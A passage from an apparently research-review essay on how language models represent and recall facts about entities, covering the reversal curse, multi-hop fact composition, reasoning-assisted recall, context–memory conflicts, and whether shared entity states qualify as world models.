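To bring the two representations together, the researchers changed what the model predicts. In their design, based on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the model predicts the vector that its own early layers produce when they process the name "Mary Stone", rather than the name's tokens. The same vector therefore represents Mary in both roles. Models with this design could reverse many facts, but they did worse with more layers or with more entities per name token. In deeper models, performance fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared each token.

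Wang and Sun attribute this to a second problem, which they call entanglement. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β list the neuron activations that the two names cause in the MLP layer that builds these vectors. One training step then changes a by

change in a = −η [(α · α) g(a) + (α · β) g(b)]

Here η is the size of the step, and −g(a) and −g(b) are the directions in which training pushes each vector. With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), α · α is 2 and α · β is 1. Whatever the model learns about b therefore also moves a, by half as much. ROME edits have similar side effects, which also depend on how much two keys overlap, but here ordinary training causes the damage.

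Replacing that layer with a memory layer that in effect gives each name its own vector removed the entanglement and raised performance considerably. Adding the memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help. The mismatch between the two roles therefore seems to be the main obstacle, at least in these small models.

When one vector serves both roles, the model can also start the next step from a conclusion it has reached. Wang and Sun trained models on statements such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", so that a model had to work out a value for Z and attach it to the name. On problems with up to about 6,500 facts, where the unknown was three steps from the known values, their design did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in the prompt. This comes close to the strong claim, since new facts changed which answers the model could give about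 other entities. But it required a purpose-built architecture in which the researchers had to specify where the entity vectors are, and they say the memory layer would impede learning if two names referred to the same entity.

Their evidence about ordinary language models is indirect, because they did not compare the two kinds of vector in a pretrained model. The country swaps in Claude provide contrary evidence. Gurnee and colleagues defined the vector for France by its effect on writing the word "France", yet replacing it with China's vector changed which capital and language the model gave. So the middle layers seem to use similar directions for a well-known country whether the model may write its name or is answering a question about it.

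### When the training data contain both directions

The simplest remedy is to train on both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that a pretrained model with one billion parameters succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks after they added a special kind of training example to the forward facts, compared with near zero without those examples.

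A model that answers in both directions may have stored one shared fact or two separate ones. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. These models were trained to fill in hidden words in a sentence, so they sometimes had to predict the first entity from the second. The training data showed most facts in both directions but left out the reverse of the test facts. On the simplest dataset, with 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, two such training methods reached 99.5% and 100% accuracy on the missing reversals. When training never hid the first entity, accuracy fell to 0%. The models learned to reverse facts only when they were trained to predict the first entity from the second.

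The researchers then compared the activations inside the MLP layers just before the model answered the forward question with those just before it answered the reverse question, and found that they were far apart. They also tested whether a linear probe could recognise the step from a fact to its own reverse. With one method, this step looked no different from the step to an unrelated fact. With the other, it looked like the step to another fact about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as distinct entries.

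The comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion. The researchers measured activations at the point where the model is about to write one entity in the forward case and a different one in the reverse case, so the activations would differ even if both answers came from a shared state. Measuring at the names themselves would be fairer. The researchers also acknowledge that there could be a nonlinear link between the two directions.

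A lookup table can answer questions in both directions if it stores each fact twice. The hand-built memory in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* does this with one neuron that turns subject and relation into the answer, and another that turns answer and relation into the subject. Separate entries would also explain why a model edited to give Lyon as the capital of France usually cannot say which country has Lyon as its capital. The edit would have changed only one entry, leaving Paris in the reverse one.

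### Two facts in one pass

Answering "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" requires two facts, one about the tower and one about France. Researchers call France, which the question does not mention, the bridge entity. If France has a state that later layers can read, finding the capital should take little further computation once the model has identified France.

Large models still often fail such questions when they must answer immediately. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) chained real facts from the Wikidata database into questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They used only chains for which the model could answer a separate question about each fact. With reasoning switched off, three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-fact questions.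 With four facts or more, they correctly answered at most 12%.

The models can chain facts, and have difficulty only when they must retrieve those facts from their weights. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 other chains as distractors, all three models answered every two-fact question correctly and at least 94% of three-fact questions.

One reason may be that the model identifies the bridge entity too late. If it works out "France" only in a late layer, the earlier layers that could have added facts about France have already run. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem and, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), found that a model often retrieves the bridge entity correctly but its higher layers fail to use it.

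The mismatch that Wang and Sun describe could have the same effect. The first step produces France as an answer, and the second step needs France as a subject. If these are different vectors, the output of the first step will not work as input to the second.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested a design that deals with both problems. They trained models on invented facts and asked two-fact questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-fact training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of these questions, and neither did a looped transformer, which runs the same layers a second time and so has another chance to look up the second fact. Zhang and Chen then built three looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary token embedding, as if the text had named it. Two of the three answered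 almost all of the questions. The second loop therefore helped only when the entity returned in the form in which the model normally reads it.

That success came from training the models on the answers alone. When Zhang and Chen trained them to predict every token, as is usual for language models, accuracy on these questions rose and then fell. The models could still recall both facts separately, but the second step had deteriorated. Ordinary training may therefore not preserve a model's ability to combine two facts in this way.

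### Composed answers and stored shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-hop question does not show that the model used the bridge entity, because the model may have needed only one step. Asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model can answer "Paris" without representing France, since "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often occur together. It may also have read the combined fact in a single sentence and stored it like any other fact.

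In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly, translated the vectors at each layer into words, and checked whether the intermediate answer appeared before the final one. When Llama 3 3B had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite clearly appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, there was no sign of the director. In 82% of cases, the signal for an intermediate answer was either fairly strong or almost absent.

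Whether a model used an intermediate step depended on how its vectors were arranged. For some tasks, adding the same fixed vector to every input's vector gives a result close to the output vector of the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the signs of an intermediate step, and it accounted for about 65% of the variation in those signs between tasks. Using an intermediate step was only weakly related to accuracy, so models seem to answer some two-hop questions correctly in one step.

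Translating the vectors into words can miss an intermediate entity, especially one whose name has several tokens, as most directors' names do. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results when they read the vectors a second way and when they intervened on them. The swaps in Claude models also support a mixture, since replacing an unstated entity such as the spider changed the final answer to many two-hop questions but not all.

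Larger models still sometimes fail to combine facts they can recall separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model fails the combined question after answering both parts correctly. On four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but the largest, with 405 billion parameters, did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model.

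Researchers who control the training data can rule out shortcuts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) extended Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies by giving everyone a friend and an enemy. The training text included combined statements, such as when a person's closest friend was born, for one group of people and only separate facts for the other. The researchers then trained the models to answer combined questions about some members of the first group and tested them on everybody else.

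| Combined statements in the training text | Two-hop accuracy, people with such statements | Two-hop accuracy, people without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Name the friend as well | 2% | 2% |
| Leave the friend's name out | 54% | 1% |
| Several formats of both kinds | 76% | 1% |

The first row comes from a Llama-style model and the others from GPT-2, but the two gave similar results throughout. Across all nine ways of adding combined statements, two-hop accuracy for the second group stayed at 1–2%. The model could answer 82% of the single-fact questions about these people in the best GPT-2 condition and 97% in another, so missing facts do not explain the failure.

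Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. Their design makes this likely, because a sentence that gives the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend lets the model store that date directly under Zinedine. Accuracy on three-hop questions, for which the text contained no such sentences, stayed at 1–2% for everyone. These models are small, with at most 774 million parameters, and the large models in Detkov's test did much better. But real training data also contain many sentences that combine facts in this way. Detkov's team excluded chains whose first and last entities are directly linked in Wikidata, which removes some shortcuts but not those a model could learn from ordinary text.

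### Writing before answering

Written reasoning helps with chained questions because it makes the bridge entity part of the input. It also helps with questions that require only one fact, which is harder to explain.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. They used two sets of trivia questions, nearly all of which ask for a single fact. Reasoning raised both accuracy and the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts, so the models were practically unable to recall some facts without it.

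Part of the gain did not depend on what the model wrote. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less. The filler can only give the model more positions at which to compute, because words fixed in advance cannot carry a result from late layers back to early ones. Apparently, some facts take more computation to retrieve than the question alone allows.

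The rest of the gain came largely from related facts. Gekhman's team extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the others in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. For example, the model at first gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after a list of the first nine.

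If the vector for Nepal contained its kings in a form usable for any question, the list should not have been necessary. The list may work because it resembles the texts from which the model learned the name, where the tenth king follows the ninth. The earlier names would then be part of the key, as the earlier sentences were in Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one biography per person. False facts in the model's reasoning can also make its final answer less accurate. On the first set of questions, the final answer was correct in 26.4% of cases when the reasoning contained at least one error, compared with 41.4% when all the facts were right. Question difficulty explains part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

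Calderon and colleagues found the same dependence on context on a larger scale. The strongest models could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the original passage, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them across both question directions and different wordings. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. It also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two, perhaps because the model can generate candidate answers and check them in the direction it has learned.

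Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of its stored facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% from the least visited. Popular subjects probably appear in more varied texts, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments found that this variety made facts easier to recall.

### Facts that the text introduces

A story can say that Ana lives in Paris and then that she moves to Tokyo. No table in the weights can contain either fact, so a model that answers "Tokyo" when asked where she lives must have taken it from the text. Li, Nye and Andreas gave early evidence in 2021 that models represent such changes. They used texts about objects whose condition changes, such as beakers that someone fills and empties. Simple probes could read an object's current condition from the model's vectors, and altering those vectors changed how the model continued the text.

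A transformer cannot update a state in place, because attention copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones. When Ana moves, the vector at the first mention of her name stays the same. The model can build a new vector that reflects the move at a later mention of her name, or it can collect the relevant sentences when it reaches the question. Both methods can produce the right answer, but only the first creates an entity state that is updated as the story changes.

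Questions about implied facts help to distinguish a lookup table from a shared entity state. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as a trillion tokens of ordinary text, then gave them three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. The models were nearly perfect at repeating a year the text stated directly. When the answer required one of the same-year statements, none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The largest reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were present. A model that kept a state for each person as it read could have worked out the year at the person's name, making the question as easy as the direct one.

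Detkov's results show that much larger models can combine facts in the prompt, but not always. Detkov's team also listed the connections in random networks of 50 to 60 points and asked the same three models to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models succeeded in only 9–40% of cases, although they could name a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time. The list contained everything they needed, so they had evidently not worked out and kept each point's position in the network while reading.

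### When the text contradicts a stored fact

A fact the model has stored can also conflict with the text. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) gave seven models a passage with a false statement about a famous person, building or artwork, followed by the entity's name and a question about that fact. It used only facts that the models could recall without the passage. The table shows how often three of the models gave the stored answer instead of the one in the text.

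| Fact | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a celebrity | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| Nationality of a celebrity | 4% | 70% | 56% |
| Artist of an artwork | 6% | 24% | 37% |
| Country of a building | 2% | 81% | 91% |

Gemma nearly always followed the text. The other two models did so for birth years but usually not for the countries of buildings. This may be because much of what a model has stored about a building, such as its city and the language of its name, also points to its country, whereas little else points to a person's year of birth. The text would then have to outweigh many related attributes to change a country, but only a single entry to change a birth year.

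These models also accept images, and they answered with the stored fact more often when a picture replaced the name. For the country of a building, Gemma's rate rose from 2% to 83%. To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues prevented the tokens of the name from attending to the passage, and the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers restored the MLP outputs from the unmodified run. Attention at the name therefore seems to weaken the MLP layers' usual recall when the passage contradicts a stored fact. With a picture, the model takes longer to recognise the entity, and the MLP layers have added the stored facts before attention can weaken their recall. Having the model reason in writing first made little difference.

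The text before a name can thus change what the MLP layers add at the name, so recall there is not a fixed lookup keyed on the name alone. It is less clear whether the passage suppresses only the attribute it contradicts or everything the model would normally add about the entity. The question cannot affect what is suppressed at the name, because it comes after the name in these prompts. Paraselli's team asked only about the contradicted fact. If a passage that moves the Eiffel Tower to Italy also made a model worse at recalling the tower's architect, the suppression would affect the whole entity. If the model instead keeps a coherent state for the entity, it should still recall the architect, and it should answer Rome rather than Paris when asked for the capital of the country where the tower stands.

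## Whether many readers of one entity state make a world model

Researchers use "world model" in at least two senses. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) observes that most systems called world models are built around predicting what will happen next. In research on the internals of language models, the term often has a weaker meaning, an internal representation of the state of the world that the text describes. A shared state for France could at most be a world model in this weaker sense, and even then trivial cases have to be ruled out.

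### A simple map from the network to the world

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the weaker sense precisely. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The world is a real living room, and the world model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network that steers the robot contains this world model if a simple function can compute the position from the network's internal state.

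Li and colleagues don't apply their definition to factual recall. The analysis of countries in the table and paragraphs below uses their conditions but is this report's own.

| Part | General meaning | For facts about countries |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The country that a text is about |
| X | The network's input | The text, such as "The capital of France is" |
| Z | The network's internal state | The residual stream vectors in a middle layer |
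| Y | The network's output | A score for every possible next token |
| M | A simplified state of the world | The country's capital, language and continent |

In their diagram, X, Z and Y form the top row. Early layers compute Z from X, and later layers compute Y from Z. W stands below X, with an arrow up to it, because people observe the world and write about it. M stands below Z, and two arrows lead to it. One comes from W and is a description that a person could give, here the list of a country's attributes. The other comes from Z and is a function g that reads the same list from the network. The network contains the world model if both routes give approximately the same result:

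description(W) = g(Z)

The function g has to be simple, usually linear, which makes it a probe. Otherwise one could choose an arbitrarily complicated g and call its output a world model.

For countries, requiring g to be linear is too weak a constraint. If 200 countries have linearly independent vectors, which is almost certain in a space of 4,000 dimensions, some linear map will produce any given assignment of attributes to them. For example, if France = (1, 0) and Japan = (0, 1), a matrix whose columns are the codes for Paris and Tokyo gives the right capitals, and swapping the columns gives the wrong ones. So g must also work for countries that the researchers did not use to fit it. The probes of Ravfogel's team passed this kind of test for people, films and buildings, though far from perfectly.

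It also matters that the state of a board game changes with every move, while the capital of France stays the same. Only the country being discussed changes from one text to the next.

### Whether the attributes are already in the word statistics

Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Their main example is a network that takes word co-occurrence counts as input. Linear projections of these counts already reflect relations like that between countries and capitals, so finding the same relations inside the network would reveal little about what it computes.

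The condition is awkward to apply to a language model because its input is text. If the simple function can treat each token separately, it can be a table that maps "France" to Paris, French and Europe, and no model could meet the condition. If the function must also work for new countries, it will fail because a token alone contains no information about the country, and nearly every model will meet the condition. A more useful comparison is with fixed word vectors, which researchers compute from the words that appear near each word.

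Such vectors contain a good deal. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used them to predict attributes of countries and cities, and reduced the error of a baseline by 30%. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from the vectors of Llama 2 models. They regard a model of space and time as a necessary ingredient of a larger world model. Barenholtz (2026) repeated their analysis with fixed vectors in *World Properties without World Models*:

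| Vectors | R² for latitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 758 km |

A predictor given only each place's country would reach an R², the share of variation that predictions account for, of 0.96, which is higher than predictions from Llama 2's vectors achieve. When Barenholtz removed from those vectors everything that country membership could predict, R² fell to 0.01 or less. Probes fitted on four continents and tested on the fifth did worse than guessing the average, whichever vectors they used. The vectors therefore indicate a place's country much better than its position on a map.

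This counts against an internal map, but less against factual recall, because (Lyon, country, France) is a fact triple. The comparison does show that fixed associations can contain many of an entity's attributes. The Wikipedia vectors have an advantage, since each belongs to an entity that somebody has already identified, while a language model has to work out the entity from its name. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama 2 7B and did not test capitals or languages.

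A better test could use facts that co-occurrence cannot distinguish. Ana, from the earlier example, was born in Paris and works in Rome, but someone born in Rome who works in Paris would have the same co-occurrence counts. A model that distinguishes the two, as the small models of Ravfogel's team did, has learned more than co-occurrence. Among real countries, the best test cases are those whose capital is not their largest city. In Rohweder's experiment on such countries, the language model correctly recalled capitals that a linear map missed. The model as a whole therefore goes beyond the strongest association, but it is less clear that the readable bundle does.

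A representation that fails this condition may still be useful to the model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives map-like arrangements of place names from one regularity: how often two places are mentioned together depends mainly on the distance between them. It also argues that such arrangements matter because models use them in their computations.

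### When the attributes are also the answers

Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no simple function can compute it from the output. They don't mean that it appears suddenly during training. The condition excludes representations that the task forces, such as a representation of sentiment in a network trained to judge the sentiment of reviews.

Factual recall doesn't seem to qualify as a world model, because the attribute that a probe finds is the same as the model's output. When the model is asked for the capital of France, both are "Paris".

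Treating the whole bundle as the state avoids part of the problem. When the question is about the continent, the output "Europe" fits dozens of countries, so it does not determine the capital or the language. If the vector at "France" contains those as well, it contains more than the answer. A question about the capital is a harder case, because "Paris" belongs to only one country and a table from capitals to languages could recover the language. The output also includes a score for every token, so "French" may still score slightly higher than other languages after a question about the capital. This could be checked by training one probe on the output scores and another on the vectors at the country names, then comparing the probes on new countries.

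The bundle still meets the wording of the condition better than its purpose. Training rewards the model for predicting the capital in some texts, the language in others and the continent in others, so every part of the bundle is something the model is trained to output. A model trained to predict the moves of a board game, by contrast, never has to output the contents of a square.

A model can give any single answer without the attributes sharing one state, however. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) offer a reason why training might produce sharing. They define learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generated the data, up to a simple transformation. They measure the complexity of a computation by its degree, which is roughly the largest number of input bits it multiplies together. For a single task, they proved that a direct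 solution never has higher complexity than one that first computes a general representation. With many tasks, the model of the hidden variables counts only once toward the total complexity. If there are d hidden bits, sharing lowers the total whenever the reductions on the individual tasks add up to more than d². With 10 hidden bits and a reduction of 3 per task, sharing lowers the total once there are 34 tasks.

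Questions about France plausibly meet this requirement for the country's identity. Once the model has identified the country from a name or description, every later question about it becomes easier. But the model still can't work out the capital from the country's identity, since the choice of city is arbitrary. The theorem therefore gives a better reason to expect a shared identity than a shared bundle of attributes.

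### Which state the answers depend on

A probe can read information that later layers ignore, so Li and colleagues also define a "causal" world model, whose state determines at least one aspect of the output. They illustrate it with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked sentiment, and when researchers fixed that neuron at 0 or 1, the network wrote negative or positive text. The state of a "causally complete" world model would determine the whole output. Li and colleagues consider such a model possible in small networks for arithmetic but unlikely in ChatGPT.

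The country swaps in Claude are good evidence for a causal state, but the results fit a state containing only the country's identity at least as well as one containing its attributes. The state's contents also affect whether it meets the other conditions for a world model. If the text names France, the country's identity is already in the input, so it isn't learned in Li and colleagues' sense. The attributes are not in the input, but they are the answers the model is asked to give.

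An entity that the text only implies provides better evidence in every respect. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, and the answer "8" would fit an octopus equally well. Replacing the vector for "spider" nevertheless changed the answer. However, the ordinary word vectors for "animal", "spins" and "webs" may well already point to spiders, so one would still have to check this.

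Finally, a world model can be "local", meaning that it works only in some contexts. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. An entity state would probably be local too, because models may form one for France but not for an obscure official, and some computations may not use it, as when Claude kept writing in Spanish after the swap to French.

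### Stricter definitions

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, ranks models by the questions people can answer with them. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) illustrates this ranking with models of the solar system. A lookup table stores answers to a fixed set of questions. A map also shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

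Li and colleagues intend their definition to cover models of the map type and exclude lookup tables. A table that lists the board after every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe would make perfect predictions, but they think calling it a model of the game is unhelpful.

A bundle of attributes is more like a table than a map. A map can store the positions of 200 capitals as 400 numbers, from which one can calculate the distances between all 19,900 pairs. A table of four attributes for each of 200 countries has 800 entries, and each entry gives the answer to one question. Geometric memory, which arranges entities by how they are related, would make a model more like a map for relations such as shared borders, but one could not work out a country's currency or language from its position in such an arrangement.

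Other definitions require the state to change. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a world model includes the probability of the next state given the current state and an action:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) likewise requires an internal state that develops over time and reflects the consequences of actions. This excludes representations that encode meaning without modelling change, such as a fixed set of facts about France. A model that reads about France moving its capital and then tracks the new situation comes closer to meeting this requirement, because the text supplies both an event and a new state.

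Kim also restates a result from causal inference: learning only to predict observations is not enough to determine what would happen under a different action. Ordinary text about France consistently links the country with Paris, French, Europe and the Seine. That pattern doesn't show that moving the capital to Lyon would change the capital's river but not the national language. Texts about countries that moved their capital, such as Brazil, may supply some of the missing information.

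*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines models' behaviour instead of their internal vectors. It considers worlds with a finite number of states and exact rules for moving between them, such as games and street networks. Its measures build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two histories lead to equivalent states exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. A coherent model should therefore allow the same continuations after any two routes to the same street corner, and different sets of continuations after routes to different corners.

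High accuracy doesn't guarantee a coherent world model. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that a language model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers randomly blocked 1% of the streets. A consistent street map would have let it find detours.

For facts, the equivalent requirement is that a model answers every further question the same way whether it is asked about "France" or "the country whose anthem is the Marseillaise", including after the capital changes. Edited models almost always fail this requirement. But testing behaviour cannot replace testing the internal state, because a large enough lookup table would also give coherent answers.

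### Levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of a thing to one internal feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts about the world. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised cases with a rule that generates them.

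They place factual recall at the static end of the middle level, where training fixes the connections. They count even a single weight linking the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco as an example. This level therefore includes the simplest kind of lookup table, and a model can reach it whether or not its facts share an entity state. Part of what a shared state adds belongs to the conceptual level, because it connects the name "France" with the country's other names and descriptions.

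A world model at the dynamic end of the middle level must represent a state that changes. An example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could read from its vectors whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When researchers changed the board state encoded in these vectors, the model made moves that were legal only on the changed board.

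Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the model can treat the squares as a system of facts. When it was trained on random games, its predicted move depended only on the squares that made the move legal, but when it was trained on expert games, the move also depended on distant squares. A comparable result for France would be that the model's answer about one attribute depends on its internal values for others.

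Their main example of principled understanding is a network that learned addition modulo 113, in which 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised the training examples, then developed a general method that also worked for sums it had never seen. Most facts about countries can't be compressed in this way, because no rule leads from France to Paris, but some can. A model that has stored the fact that France uses the euro can apply a rule to every French city instead of storing a currency for each. It would then have more than a set of separate entries.

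### The database objection

A database might contain the row "France, Paris, French, Europe, euro". One query can read the capital from it and another the language, and many programs can use it at once. If someone replaces this row with the one for China, all the answers change together, more reliably than they do in Claude. Yet few people would say that the database has a model of the world, which suggests that having many readers of one state is not enough to make a world model.

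An entity state with many readers is a world model under one definition. Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities, such as a database of people and their addresses. But Marcus denies that language models have such representations. According to Marcus, nobody can point to where a model stores everything about a particular person or to the procedure that updates it. As an example of the result, Marcus says that ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although his birthplace is on the first page of his Wikipedia article.

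Later experiments weaken half of this criticism. For some entities, researchers have found a neuron or a direction that affects many answers, though it may only identify the entity. They still have no reliable way to change one fact about that entity so that the model's other answers reflect the consequences.

Those who find Marcus's definition too broad could use Li and colleagues' conditions to exclude the row. It is neither learned nor emergent, because someone entered its values and queries return them unchanged. But much the same objection applies to facts in a language model.

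The best reply in favour of language models is that a database designer has already done most of the modelling. Before anyone can fill in the row for France, the designer has to decide that France is one entity, that "the French Republic" is another name for it, and that every country has a capital and a language. A language model receives only text, so training has to produce the equivalent of the row, its columns and the queries, and make them work together.

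That is a real difference, but it concerns how the representation came about. A network that learned a complete table of tic-tac-toe positions by itself would still have only a table. The reply shows that the network has learned which pieces of text concern the same thing, but not that it represents how the facts about that thing depend on each other.

Counting an entity state's readers can't settle whether it is a world model either. Mitchell points out that a model is useful only to a user who can interpret it, and Andreas says we should ask how much work the user has to do. In a language model, the later layers are the user. If the state only identifies the country as France and later layers look up each attribute, those layers do almost all the work. The state would still have as many readers as one that contained every answer.

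### What fan-out would need in addition

An ordinary table row can hold "France, Tokyo, French, Europe" as easily as the true values. A model of countries should represent constraints between attributes, so that some combinations are impossible and changing one value changes others. Databases can have such rules, and a spreadsheet recalculates its totals when an entry changes, so both are closer to a model than a plain list of values is.

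The dependencies between facts also have to be correct. "German" and "Berlin" often occur together, but if France made German its official language, its capital would still be Paris. A model that gave Berlin as the capital would be relying on the association between the two words. Swapping whole countries cannot reveal this mistake, because all the attributes are supposed to change. A better experiment would change one attribute in the internal state and check both the facts that should change as a result and the facts that should stay the same. RippleEdits already contains questions of both kinds, though researchers have mostly used it to test changes to a model's weights.

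The model would also have to be able to update the state. If a text says the French capital has moved to Lyon, the model should be able to retrieve the new capital whether a question identifies France by its name, an alias or its national anthem, even after several paragraphs about something else.

The third addition is inference to facts that no text has stated. Researchers could train a model on text about invented countries that gives each country's capital and each city's river, but never states which river runs through a country's capital. They could then replace the capital in the model's internal state with another city and ask for the river. The model should name the new capital's river, even if that country and city never appeared together in training.

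As with ripple effects, a model could pass by looking up the two facts in turn. If it did this reliably for every route to the country and every later change, its lookups would together do what a world model is supposed to do. The two accounts would then differ only on where in the network the facts are combined, which seems a poor reason not to call the lookups a world model.
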